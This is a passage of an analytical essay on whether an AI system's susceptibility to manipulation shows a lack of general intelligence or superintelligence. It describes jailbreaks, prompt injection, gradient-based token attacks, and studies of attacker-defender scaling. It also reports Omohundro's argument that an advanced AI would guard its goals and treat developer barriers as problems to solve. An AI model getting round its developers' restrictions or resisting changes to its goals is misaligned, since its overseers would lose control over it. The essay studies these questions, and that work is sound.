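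Greenspan's loss is a clear case of manipulation, because Madoff created false records to get people to hand over their money. Manipulation also played some part in Newton's loss, since the company's directors pushed up the share price, partly by lending people money to buy shares. But Newton lost money mostly through bad judgement. He had already sold once, and a member of Parliament, Archibald Hutcheson, had published calculations showing that the shares were overpriced. Newton could have lost money in much the same way in a bubble that involved no manipulation.

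This distinction also applies to the AI shopkeeper Claudius. Employees talked it into giving discounts, but it passed up a profitable sale without being manipulated. Only the discounts are relevant to whether vulnerability to manipulation shows a lack of intelligence.

Greenspan's case also shows that someone can understand deception in general without having the knowledge needed to detect a particular fraud. An expert on gullibility may be unable to tell a plausible investment return from an impossible one. But people remember these stories because the victims were so clever, so while the stories show that such people can be fooled, we can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

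### Are people less gullible than we suppose?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors on epistemic vigilance, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. He holds that propaganda, advertising and demagogues mostly fail to change minds, and work best when they tell people what they already believe or want to hear. Many false beliefs also survive because they have little effect on what people do. Someone may, for example, repeat a wild rumour about a shop without ever acting as if it were true.

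If Mercier is right, people are not easy to manipulate, so the analogy between people and AI systems is weaker than it looks. The headline studies give his view some support. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged about 68% of headlines correctly and had no overall tendency to believe them. But roughly half of the headlines were false, unlike the news that people see online. Familiar headlines also seemed truer, whether or not they were. A liar can make a claim familiar by repeating it, as did the con artist who fooled a search engine's AI.

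Fraud can also be profitable when few people are gullible. If only one person in 10,000 falls for an email, a swindler who sends ten million will still find a thousand victims. Mercier's view mainly concerns how people handle information in ordinary life, whereas the swindler looks for the few who are easiest to fool. So Mercier's view can't support the strict version of the argument, but it does support a difference of degree between people and AI systems, which is all the probabilistic version requires.

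Humans also provide less evidence about general intelligence as such than their number might suggest, because all eight billion share roughly the same kind of brain and a long evolutionary history of living among others who might deceive them. Their vulnerability shows that a generally intelligent system can be manipulated, but not what share of all possible generally intelligent systems would be easy to manipulate. Similarly, a thousand losses by one version of KataGo can't show how all Go programs play.

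### Putting a person in a chatbot's position

People and chatbots also face manipulation under very different conditions. One way to separate the effects of these conditions from those of intelligence is to imagine a person working as a chatbot does. If that person became as easy to exploit as the chatbot, the conditions would explain the difference in vulnerability.

A bank clerk who remembered a swindler's failed tricks would notice what was happening and might call the police. If the swindler could wipe the clerk's memory after each failure, the clerk would be no more suspicious of the hundredth trick than of the first, and the swindler could keep improving it. Attackers can do this to a chatbot by starting a new conversation. Mineault and colleagues describe a similar method for image classifiers, in which an attacker changes an input step by step and uses each answer to choose the next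 change, without seeing inside the program.

Dezfouli and colleagues came close to testing this. They couldn't run a long search against real people, so they ran it against a frozen network that imitated people. The resulting adversary got the network to choose the target square 76.4% of the time and real people 70%. Much of the attack's effect carried over from the network, which suggests that people seem resistant partly because an attacker can't reset them and try again.

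Copying also helps attackers in a way that has nothing to do with intelligence. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of falling for a forged letter, about ten will fall for it, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. Now suppose that 1,000 identical copies of a model always react alike, and that any given letter has a 1% chance of working on them. The average is still ten, but each letter works on either all the copies or none. An attacker can test letters privately on one copy and send out only one that works. Real copies don't always react alike, because a model's output can vary, but successful attacks in the Arena often worked again on the same model. A thousand perfect copies of Newton would also share his weaknesses, and each would be as intelligent as he was.

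Memory is harder to classify. Someone who can no longer form lasting memories could be cheated by the same swindler every morning, and most people would still call them intelligent. But Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory storage in their definition of general intelligence, so by that definition a system that can't remember yesterday's fraud lacks part of it. If the system could have kept the memory but its developer chose to erase it, the forgetting shows little about the system's abilities.

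The chance to consult other people is mostly a matter of circumstances too, but using it well takes judgement. The students in the phishing study sought more information about only 7% or 8% of emails, and those who did so more often tended to be more intelligent (r = 0.34). Some of the students' ideas for finding out more were good, such as asking IT staff, but others were risky, such as clicking on the link or replying to the sender. Failing to consult anyone doesn't show poor judgement in a chatbot that has nobody to ask, but it is harder to excuse in a shopkeeper like Claudius, which had a boss and could contact the whole office.

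Learning from being fooled bears most directly on intelligence, at least on Chollet's definition. People can learn to resist false information. Sultan and colleagues say "inoculation", which warns people about misleading claims or techniques before they meet them, is known to improve judgements about news. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reviews 42 studies of such training, with 42,530 participants. But 35 of the studies measured the results immediately, so they show little about whether the effect lasts.

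Warnings can even backfire. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) presents two reviews of the research and explains that people who expect a very persuasive message may agree with it in advance, to avoid the embarrassment of being won over later. Others moderate their views to seem open-minded. Warnings therefore don't reliably make people resist, and warned AI agents also varied widely in their resistance. Still, a person who has lost money to one fraud can apply the lesson to a different one years later, whereas KataGo and Claudius both learned much less from their losses.

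The other difference that seems to concern intelligence is how crude a trick can be and still work. Few adults would let a customer pay for store credit with that same credit, as one of Andon Labs' agents did. The mistake suggests a gap in judgement that resets and copying can't explain, since it took only one customer and one conversation. But how crude a trick is depends partly on its target. A change too small for people to notice may strongly affect a classifier, just as a well-timed smiling face can sway a person but have no effect on a spam filter. People also fall for some tricks that look absurd afterwards, as the restaurant managers did when they obeyed a hoax caller.

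A fair test would use the same trick on people and models doing the same job, with the same information, memory and time. Veerabadran and colleagues came close to this with altered pictures and found people much harder to mislead. The trials of the AI shop didn't include a human shopkeeper serving the same customers, so they can't show how much better a person would have done.

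## Telling a missing ability from a blocked one

A system can fail even a fair test because it lacks the ability or because something stops it from using the ability. A violinist who plays badly at an audition may be a poor violinist or may have a fever, and a listener can't tell which from the audition alone. Similarly, an AI agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email may lack the relevant ability, or something may have stopped the agent from using it.

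In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms "competence" and "performance" for this difference. Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone does on a given occasion, which other factors can impair. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident, despite knowing the past tense of "swim". An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge.

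Philosophers describe something similar about dispositions, properties such as fragility that show only in certain conditions. A glass vase packed in thick bubble wrap will survive a fall, but it is still fragile because the glass hasn't changed. The wrapping masks the fragility, and an ability can be masked in the same way.

The obstacle can be outside a system, like the bubble wrap, or inside it, like a lapse of attention. Manipulation usually involves both, since the attacker supplies a trick that exploits some weakness in the system.

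### Comparing people and machines fairly

Firestone borrows a method from psychologists who study infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at one in which it rests on something. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

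Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. This made it much more likely that he lacked the capacity for language, not just the right vocal tract.

Firestone proposes three ways to compare people and machines fairly. Researchers can give machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they blurred images roughly as the eye does before showing them to classifiers. They can give people the limits of machines, for example by making them choose from a fixed list of labels. Or they can give each group the task that suits it.

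The third approach overturned one apparent difference between human and machine vision. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapses if the piece is any smaller. Classifiers' accuracy fell only gradually on the same pieces, so researchers concluded that people rely on distinct features and machines do not. But they had chosen those pieces by testing people. When another team chose pieces by testing machines, the machines' accuracy also collapsed at a certain size.

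Some differences between people and machines remain even when both face the same constraints. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same. The networks could learn to tell whether two objects touched, but they did little or no better than guessing at the same-or-different task. People find that task trivial when choosing between the same two answers. Firestone considers this a real difference in ability.

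Firestone asks how closely machines resemble people, which he treats as a separate question from whether they are intelligent. His method still applies to manipulation, because an investigator who follows it removes a suspected obstacle before deciding what a failure means.

### What can hide a language model's ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction unevenly. Researchers readily suspect that a model that succeeds lacks the ability and got the answer some other way, but they rarely consider that a model that fails might have the ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a capable model fail.

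A test may require a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They can ask it which sentence is better, or check which one it assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because a model can track grammar without being good at answering questions about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to possible answers may show the relevant ability.

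A model may also have too little computation available. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. The person had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what it was. After a few rounds of internal processing it favoured "jars", but with more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

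The last kind of obstacle is interference, in which a network has learned a general method for a task but another process inside it can push towards a different answer. Researchers observed this in networks that had learned a general method for a form of addition. Answers the networks had memorised earlier still caused mistakes until further training removed those answers.

Interference is the most similar of these to successful manipulation. The agents that rated bad advice correctly and then followed it may have had sound judgement but also a trained habit of going along with suggestions, which overrode it. This is a guess about their internal processing, and Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct way to check such a guess is to look inside the model, as researchers did with the addition networks.

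Millière extends his own diagnosis of jailbreaks to models that reason step by step, so he has at least considered whether more computation would help, even though the diagnosis may seem to ignore the advice above.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing an ability because a machine exercises it in an unfamiliar way. Whether a network can add depends on how generally its method works. One that learned a general method could add even if no person used that method, but one that looked up each sum in an enormous table could not, because it would have no answer for a sum missing from the table.

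The opposite mistake is to hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to tests of grammar, where critics may expect near-perfect scores from a network while excusing people's mistakes as slips.

Fooled image classifiers are hard to judge by either standard. The patterns they respond to could be noise, real features of the data, or artefacts, which arise from the way an instrument processes what it receives. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed. A naive listener will think it has, but someone who knows the cause can use the drop to work out the train's speed. A classifier that relies on an artefact may likewise be picking up useful information and misusing it.

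### What it takes to have a capability

To tell a missing ability from a blocked one, we need to say what it means for a model to have an ability it isn't showing. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". On their account, an output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of it is that it is directed at that task. This use of "tries" doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

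They suggest testing this by changing the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the user first tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, a model that obeys will still get 23 + 34 right, but its answer won't change when the numbers do, so the correct answer isn't evidence that it can add.

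This account explains jailbreaks well. Safety training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt a harmful task, without changing its chance of success if it tries. A jailbreak gets the model to try. A filter that blocks every harmful answer would mask the ability without removing it, just as bubble wrap protects a glass from breaking but leaves the glass fragile.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability more strictly than Harding and Sharadin do. It requires a model's average performance across many questions and prompts to be well above a baseline, and to stay there after minor changes to the meaning of either. Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions in which a model does best, so a model that works well with only one style of prompt could meet their definition but not the stricter one. Their approach is useful for learning what a model could do with skilled help,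 but someone who has to rely on the model in unpredictable conditions will prefer the stricter definition.

### The case for a missing ability

Others argue that adversarial failures show a system never understood the task. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, argue for part of this view without relying on such failures. They hold that a machine can solve tasks by following a sequence of steps, and that its success can be explained without attributing understanding to it. If they are right, there is no reason to suppose that a trick has blocked understanding the system otherwise has.

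But this only weakly supports the argument from manipulation. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco define computational intelligence as the ability to learn to solve a specific task efficiently and accurately, and say that a system can have it without understanding anything. They set general intelligence aside as a broader idea. Someone who accepts their conclusion could therefore agree that a fooled model doesn't understand and still call it intelligent.

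Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell make a stronger case, which Millière and Rathkopf discuss. In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must work out what happens to MNO. Language models had matched or beaten the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy, since an unfamiliar alphabet shouldn't matter to someone who has grasped the idea.

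Taylor Webb and colleagues, who reported the original result, replied that the new alphabet requires a model to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as one that runs code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. On this view, the models could find analogies, but poor counting kept them from showing it.

If that reply is right, the models should do much better once they have a counting tool. Even then, the obstacle would itself be a missing ability. A child who can add may fail a word problem because they read badly, so the failure shows a missing ability, though not in arithmetic. This matters more for general intelligence than for any single skill, because general intelligence covers a wide range of skills. A defender who blames a model's failure on its counting, memory or attention rather than its reasoning may still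 be describing a gap in its general intelligence.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, looks at why a system gets ordinary cases right. A program for detecting Covid in chest X-rays scored very well in tests, partly because the infected and healthy patients' images came from different collections. Images in one collection tended to have more space above the shoulders, and the program had learned to use that difference. If it then fails at a new hospital, the failure shows that it had never been detecting only the disease, even when its answers were right.

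Vandenburgh doesn't require a system to withstand every deliberate attack, however, because human judgement can't either. A determined trickster can disguise mules as zebras. In another well-known example, a driver passes through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at the one real barn. The driver's eyesight is as good as ever, but the driver doesn't know that the barn is real, because it could so easily have been a fake. Vandenburgh is concerned with how likely such tricks are in the place where someone uses the system.

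This argument is about knowledge and trust, not intelligence. Moving an email assistant from an inbox with honest senders to one where some senders try to manipulate it can make its summaries untrustworthy, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### Tests that stop anyone explaining every failure away

If we explain a model's failures as a blocked ability, the claim that it has the ability can become impossible to disprove. When the model fails, its defender can blame the wording of the question. If it fails with better wording, the defender can blame the length of the text, then the training, then something nobody has thought of yet. If the model never demonstrates the ability, these explanations give nobody a reason to believe it has it.

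This could happen even to careful researchers who follow the procedure that Harding and Sharadin recommend, which is to discard outputs that don't count as attempts before calculating how often a model succeeds. Discarding enough failures this way could make almost any model look capable. Harding and Sharadin recommend deciding in advance what counts as an attempt, and they warn against crediting a model with an ability that it tries to use only in a very narrow range of cases.

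Critics also have to be careful when interpreting a single failure. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a failed question may result from ambiguous wording, random variation in the model's output, or software that misread the answer. It looks for a pattern across similar questions before diagnosing a weakness.

Both sides can avoid these mistakes by naming a suspected obstacle, saying what result would count against their view, and then removing the obstacle. Four tests of this kind cover most failures under manipulation.

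If a model fails a task but succeeds after a small change of wording that doesn't give away the answer, it already had at least some of the ability. This was the case for the agents that resisted planted instructions after a reminder. Conversely, a success that disappears under small changes of wording may never have shown the ability.

**Can the system identify its error when asked?** A model that can explain what went wrong has the relevant knowledge in some form. But asking suggests that there is an error, so a model that tends to agree with users may admit to mistakes it didn't make. The questioner should also ask about correct answers to see whether the model defends them.

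**Does the failure spread to related tasks?** A model that lacks a concept should make mistakes wherever that concept matters, even when nobody is attacking it. For example, if a model can't tell a stranger's orders from its user's, it should also make mistakes when asked who wrote which passage.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers a more exact version of this test. It measures how well a model does a task without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps that the task depends on, and with false answers to those steps. Suppose an email assistant obeys planted instructions when left alone but ignores them once someone tells it who wrote each passage. The assistant then knows how to use that information but has trouble working it out on its own. If it still obeys the instructions after being told, the problem is how it uses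 the information.

**Does retraining on a few examples remove the failure?** If so, Harding and Sharadin think this is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* instead calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. The two views agree when a model needs only a reminder or when it needs a huge training programme, but they can disagree about cases in between.

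When a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin, most image classifiers label it "elephant". Researchers trained networks on a large set of pictures in which only shape indicated the correct label, and those networks then chose "cat". Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape but had never needed to. The experiment is better evidence that such networks can learn to use shape than that they could already do so.

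Retraining can also hide a failure without fixing it. Li (2026) found in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that defences against prompt injection often respond to text that looks like an attack, whatever its purpose. A test of a retrained model therefore needs new tricks that don't resemble the training examples. KataGo did badly against such tricks because it learned to defend against one ring attack at a time.

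These tests won't always agree, and none is decisive alone. A model probably has the ability if it recovers with a reminder, can find its own mistake and handles related tasks well. If it does none of these, it probably lacks the ability, and anyone who argues otherwise would need to name a specific obstacle and show that removing it helps.

### Mathematics with a sentence about cats

Irrelevant sentences are a good way to try out the tests, because anyone who understands a mathematics problem should be able to ignore them. The irrelevant detail in the kiwi problem was still about kiwis, but Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that could make a model answer wrongly when added to any problem.

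Researchers had one language model rewrite problems repeatedly until another, DeepSeek V3, got them wrong. This worked for 574 of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had previously solved. They then tried the 574 successful versions on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step, and 114 worked again. People who checked these attacks found that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, so a different answer might have been correct for the rest.

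The team picked three sentences that didn't depend on the problem. One advised the reader to save at least 20% of their earnings, another said that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the third asked whether the answer could be around 175. In one example, the problem is to find the chance of at least ten heads in twelve flips of a fair coin when the first two are heads. The answer is 7/128, but a model answered 7/32 when the problem included the sentence about cats.

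On 225 new problems, DeepSeek R1 normally made errors 1.5% of the time, and the three sentences together raised this to 4.5%. For a smaller model trained on R1's answers, the error rate rose to 8%, nearly three times its normal level.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The combined rate counts every problem on which any of the three sentences led to an error, so the model had three chances to go wrong. If 1.5% is the chance of an error in one ordinary attempt, and attempts are independent, then three ordinary attempts would produce at least one error

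1 − 0.985³

of the time, or about 4.4%. That is almost the whole of the reported 4.5%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the sentences may still have had some effect.

The results for single sentences are a better guide. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, but the sentence about cats apparently made no difference to R1. It raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter, yet according to the study's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. With only 225 problems, an error rate of 1.5% means three or four wrong answers, so a few chance errors could change these ratios considerably.

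One of the published examples is also mistaken. In it, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. A model changes its answer for Bob's weight from 171.43 to 160 after the question about 175. But 160 is correct, because Jim then weighs 40, and 160 − 120 = 40, which is a quarter of Bob's weight.

R1 passes the wording test in mathematics, because it solves more than 98% of the problems without the extra sentence. A harder test would be to keep the sentence and tell R1 to ignore anything irrelevant. If R1 then solved the problems, it could already tell relevant information from irrelevant information.

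To apply the second test, a researcher would show the model its wrong answer and ask which sentences it had needed. A model that identifies the text about cats as irrelevant has some ability to judge relevance, even if it didn't use that ability the first time.

The failure doesn't seem to occur throughout mathematics. Rajeev and colleagues drew their problems from nine sources, and the extra sentences caused no errors on one of them, a set of competition problems. But every model tested had trouble with the kiwi problems, whose irrelevant details looked as if they might matter. So the models may be weak at deciding which facts a problem needs, and a remark about cats is too obviously irrelevant to expose that weakness often.

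Examples with cats would not be enough for the retraining test, because a model might learn only to skip sentences about animals. It would then get a problem about how many hours a cat sleeps wrong. The examples used after retraining would need to include new kinds of irrelevant sentences, as well as problems in which an odd-looking sentence matters.

So the best reading of R1's results is that it had the mathematical ability but distractions occasionally blocked it. The kiwi results are stronger evidence of a missing ability, but the ability in question is selecting relevant information, not arithmetic. All these models are old by now, so the results don't show how easily the models of late 2026 are distracted.

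### How much a failure should change the probability

The tests also help with the probabilistic version of the argument, because they affect how likely a failure would be in a generally intelligent system. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much that changes the probability that the system lacks general intelligence.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being generally intelligent, and some trick would work on 90% of generally intelligent systems and on all other systems. Finding that the trick works on this system lowers the chance that it is generally intelligent only slightly, from 50% to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9). If the trick were so crude that it would work on only 20% of generally intelligent systems, but still on all others, the chance would fall to about 17% (0.2 ÷ 1.2).

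The starting probability matters as well, as the table shows. It assumes throughout that all other systems are vulnerable.

| Generally intelligent systems that would be vulnerable | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 20% | 2% | 17% | 64% |

These numbers are illustrative, but two people who start with different beliefs can reasonably disagree about the same failure. Someone who was 90% sure that a model is generally intelligent should still think so after watching it fall for a crude trick, though with much less confidence.

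The assumption that all other systems are vulnerable favors the argument, because some, such as the pocket calculator, are not. If only 90% of the other systems were vulnerable, as in the first row of the table, discovering that a system is vulnerable would not change the probability.

The choice between 90% and 20% depends on how one describes the failure. Every human being can be manipulated somehow, so showing that an AI system can be too should count for very little. Showing that it let a customer pay for store credit with the same store credit should count for more, because few adults would allow that. People who use the argument should therefore describe the trick as exactly as they can, and count the attempts that failed as well as the one that worked.

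A follow-up test can change the probability again. The system whose probability of general intelligence dropped to 17% after it fell for a crude trick could be asked to find its own mistake. Suppose that, among systems that fall for the trick, 80% of the generally intelligent ones would find the mistake, compared with 40% of the others. The probability would then rise to about 29% if the system succeeded and drop to about 6% if it failed.

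## Whether a superintelligence could be manipulated by weaker minds

Vulnerability to manipulation is better evidence against superintelligence than against general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as thinking far better than people do in virtually every domain of interest, which should include seeing through liars. The bluntest version of this argument, which Ren and colleagues mention but don't endorse, is that anything fooled by simple adversarial changes to its input is "not a true superintelligence", but a stronger case can be made.

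Detectives, diplomats and fraud investigators have to work out what other people know, want and are hiding. They compare a story with the known facts and ask who gains if they believe it. This is reasoning from evidence, much like medical diagnosis. Other work depends on it too, because anyone who negotiates a contract, hires staff or builds on another laboratory's data has to decide whom to believe. A system that judged people worse than an ordinary adult does would therefore be bad at many tasks, probably too many for it to qualify as a superintelligence if that means outperforming humans at "virtually" all tasks.

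Manipulating others seems to draw on the same ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to talk other models into giving harmful answers. The attackers' success correlated more strongly with their multiple-choice test scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and mathematics. Such tests don't measure persuasiveness directly, but Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on psychological insight. A system with far more of that insight than any human could work out how it would deceive a system like itself, and watch for those methods.

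A similar argument appears in the debate about AI goals. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* considers the prediction that a superintelligence told to maximise human happiness might rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. It finds an apparent inconsistency in the idea that a system could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable yet have such an odd idea of benevolence. A common reply is that the system might understand exactly what people meant and still pursue the goal its makers gave it. This reply also limits the argument from manipulation, because the agents that followed advice they had rated as bad already understood that it was bad, so more understanding might not have helped them.

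### Why a capable agent would repair its own weaknesses

Intelligence protects a system from manipulation only if the system uses it for that purpose. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) gave a reason to expect that it would. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design or goals, will tend to study and improve themselves unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency.

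His argument starts from a definition of exploitation in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper. Someone exploits a system when the system loses resources and, by its own values, gets nothing in return. Suppose a traveller would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. A swindler can sell the traveller a $100 ticket to each preferred city in turn. After three trips, all happily agreed to, the traveller is back at the start and $300 poorer. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid all such traps only if it behaves as though it assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

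Competitors have an incentive to look for inconsistencies like the traveller's, so markets and evolution tend to remove them. But they remove only weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would consider "all possible vulnerabilities" and remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources.

Omohundro thinks a superintelligence would also protect its goals. A book-loving agent might take a suggestion from a malicious arsonist and end up with the goal of burning books. Everything it did afterwards would serve that new goal, which would be a disaster by the standard of its original one. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to make its goals explicit and guard them. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might deliberately acquire a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter its enemy.

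If he is right, a superintelligence would treat its own gullibility as a defect and try to fix it without waiting for developers to train it away. But it might not be able to find the flaw, especially if the flaw affects the judgement it uses to inspect itself. KataGo gained little from extra search because it evaluated the new positions with the same faulty network. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from false evidence, as with the player in Legg and Hutter's banknote trap, who reasons well and still gets shot.

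The argument also assumes that the system can change itself, but its developers might not allow that. Omohundro doubts they could prevent it, because a powerful enough system would treat any barrier as another problem to solve.

### What an attacker needs

Exploiting a weakness in an opponent doesn't require greater overall ability. A novice-level adversary beat the Go program KataGo by exploiting one kind of position, and Wang and colleagues concluded from those games that making systems robust will take a dedicated effort. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that people working on AI safety have often assumed that robustness would come naturally with capability. It expects even AI systems powerful enough to transform society to be exploitable.

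A familiar saying in computer security is that the defender has to be right every time and the attacker only once. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of trick, and a system has an independent 99.99% chance of resisting each kind. The chance that it resists all of them is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

or about 37%, so it probably has a weakness somewhere. But the attacker still has to find the weakness. If exactly one kind of trick works and the attacker tries them in random order, the search will take about 5,000 attempts on average. A superintelligence that remembered those attempts would have had thousands of warnings.

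An attacker with a private copy of the system gives no such warning. The search is also much faster for someone who has the system's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a method that adds ten arbitrary tokens to a text. It calculates from the weights which replacement tokens look most likely to cause a wrong answer, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The person running the program needs no insight into the model, so it hardly matters whether the person or the model is more intelligent.

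A superintelligence's owner would presumably guard its weights closely, and nobody knows whether this kind of search would work on such a system. But the method shows that a weaker mind doesn't have to outthink a stronger one to manipulate it if it can run the stronger one's program as often as it likes.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues in his 2026 essay *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing* that no model can be made impossible to jailbreak. He wrote it after the American government, by his account, told Anthropic that it could reopen its Fable model to the world if it made the model un-jailbreakable. He compares this to demanding a house that nobody could burgle. An attacker who keeps trying becomes more likely to succeed, even if each attempt has only a small chance, and may not need to send a suspicious message, because 200 prompts that each look harmless can add up to something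 dangerous.

This describes the problem with current models well, but a superintelligence might be much better than we are at noticing what 200 harmless requests add up to. Goertzel also describes a defence that weakens the saying about attackers and defenders. If a language model's answer looks risky, the system holds it back while several different checks examine what it would allow the user to do. Any one check can block the answer, so an attacker has to be lucky with all of them. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous answers, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If the checks share a blind spot, however, up to 10% could get through. Goertzel thinks one company's checks are likely to fail together, and he uses this to argue for open development, which he also practises.

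### Whether attackers keep up

Attackers can use AI too. Ren and colleagues list the argument that greater intelligence doesn't make robustness easier, because attackers become more powerful along with defenders and discover more vulnerabilities. They name it after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

They also give a counterargument, that systems should become harder to fool as they become more intelligent. Making a model more robust implies that it has better internal representations and can handle harder situations, and this kind of generalisation is "the essence of intelligence".

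Ren and colleagues call both arguments dubious, but their measurements on image classifiers give some support to each. Classifiers that generalised better, as measured by their accuracy on ordinary pictures, also tended to be more accurate on naturally occurring pictures that are hard to classify (a correlation of 0.98). However, they tended to be less resistant to alterations calculated by an attacker (a correlation of −0.42).

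Howe and colleagues tested the race between attack and defence more directly by attacking language models of very different sizes that they had trained to sort texts, for example into spam and ordinary email. Size alone did not reliably protect the models. When the task was to tell whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family but less than 20% of the time against the largest. In one comparison on the spam task, though, attacks succeeded more often against the larger model, which was more than fifty times the size of the smaller one.

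They then trained models on successful attacks and compared how much computing power each side needed. When both sides doubled their computing power, attackers gained. As an invented example, suppose the attacker needs only about 41% more computing power each time the defender doubles its own. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times its original computing power and the attacker only 32 times. That looks worse than the Red Queen's position, because the defender increases its computing power faster than the attacker and still falls behind.

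But the attackers' advantage shrank as the models got bigger. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more resources than defending it. The largest models in these experiments had about 14 billion parameters and most of the tasks were simple, so applying the results to a superintelligence is a large extrapolation. Still, they don't support the view that attackers will always be able to keep up with larger models.

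Panfilov and colleagues' results are more encouraging for the defender. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, after removing the attackers' safety training so they wouldn't refuse. More capable models were better attackers, and most of them were also harder to attack. The capability gap between attacker and target mattered most. Attacks worked well when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable. Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers to become less effective as models surpass them in capability.

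Panfilov and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* in support, but in that paper the more capable models did slightly worse against jailbreaks. The studies used different models and attacks, so both results could be right. Panfilov and colleagues also found four early Llama models that were much more robust than their capability would predict, so the capability gap doesn't explain everything. They acknowledge that their account could miss a weak model trained specially to attack, which is what KataGo's adversary was.

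If the gap in capability matters most, the Red Queen argument only partly addresses whether weaker minds could manipulate a superintelligence. A person who fools a superintelligence with the help of an equally capable AI hasn't shown that weaker minds can do so, because the AI that found the trick wasn't weaker. This objection doesn't apply if the AI helper is less capable than its target.

### Three claims about a superintelligence

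People who say a superintelligence couldn't be manipulated may mean that it would have no exploitable flaw, that unaided people couldn't find one, or that it would notice and recover if someone did. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

It is very unlikely that a superintelligence would have no exploitable flaw at all. Even Omohundro expects a system to remove only the weaknesses that are worth the cost of removing. Casper describes several flaws that might do no harm in ordinary situations. In one, somebody hands an agent one of two envelopes and says that each contains at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. If the agent's envelope contains X dollars, it may reason that the other is equally likely to contain 2X or half of X. The expected value of switching is then

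½ × 2X + ½ × ½X = 1.25X.

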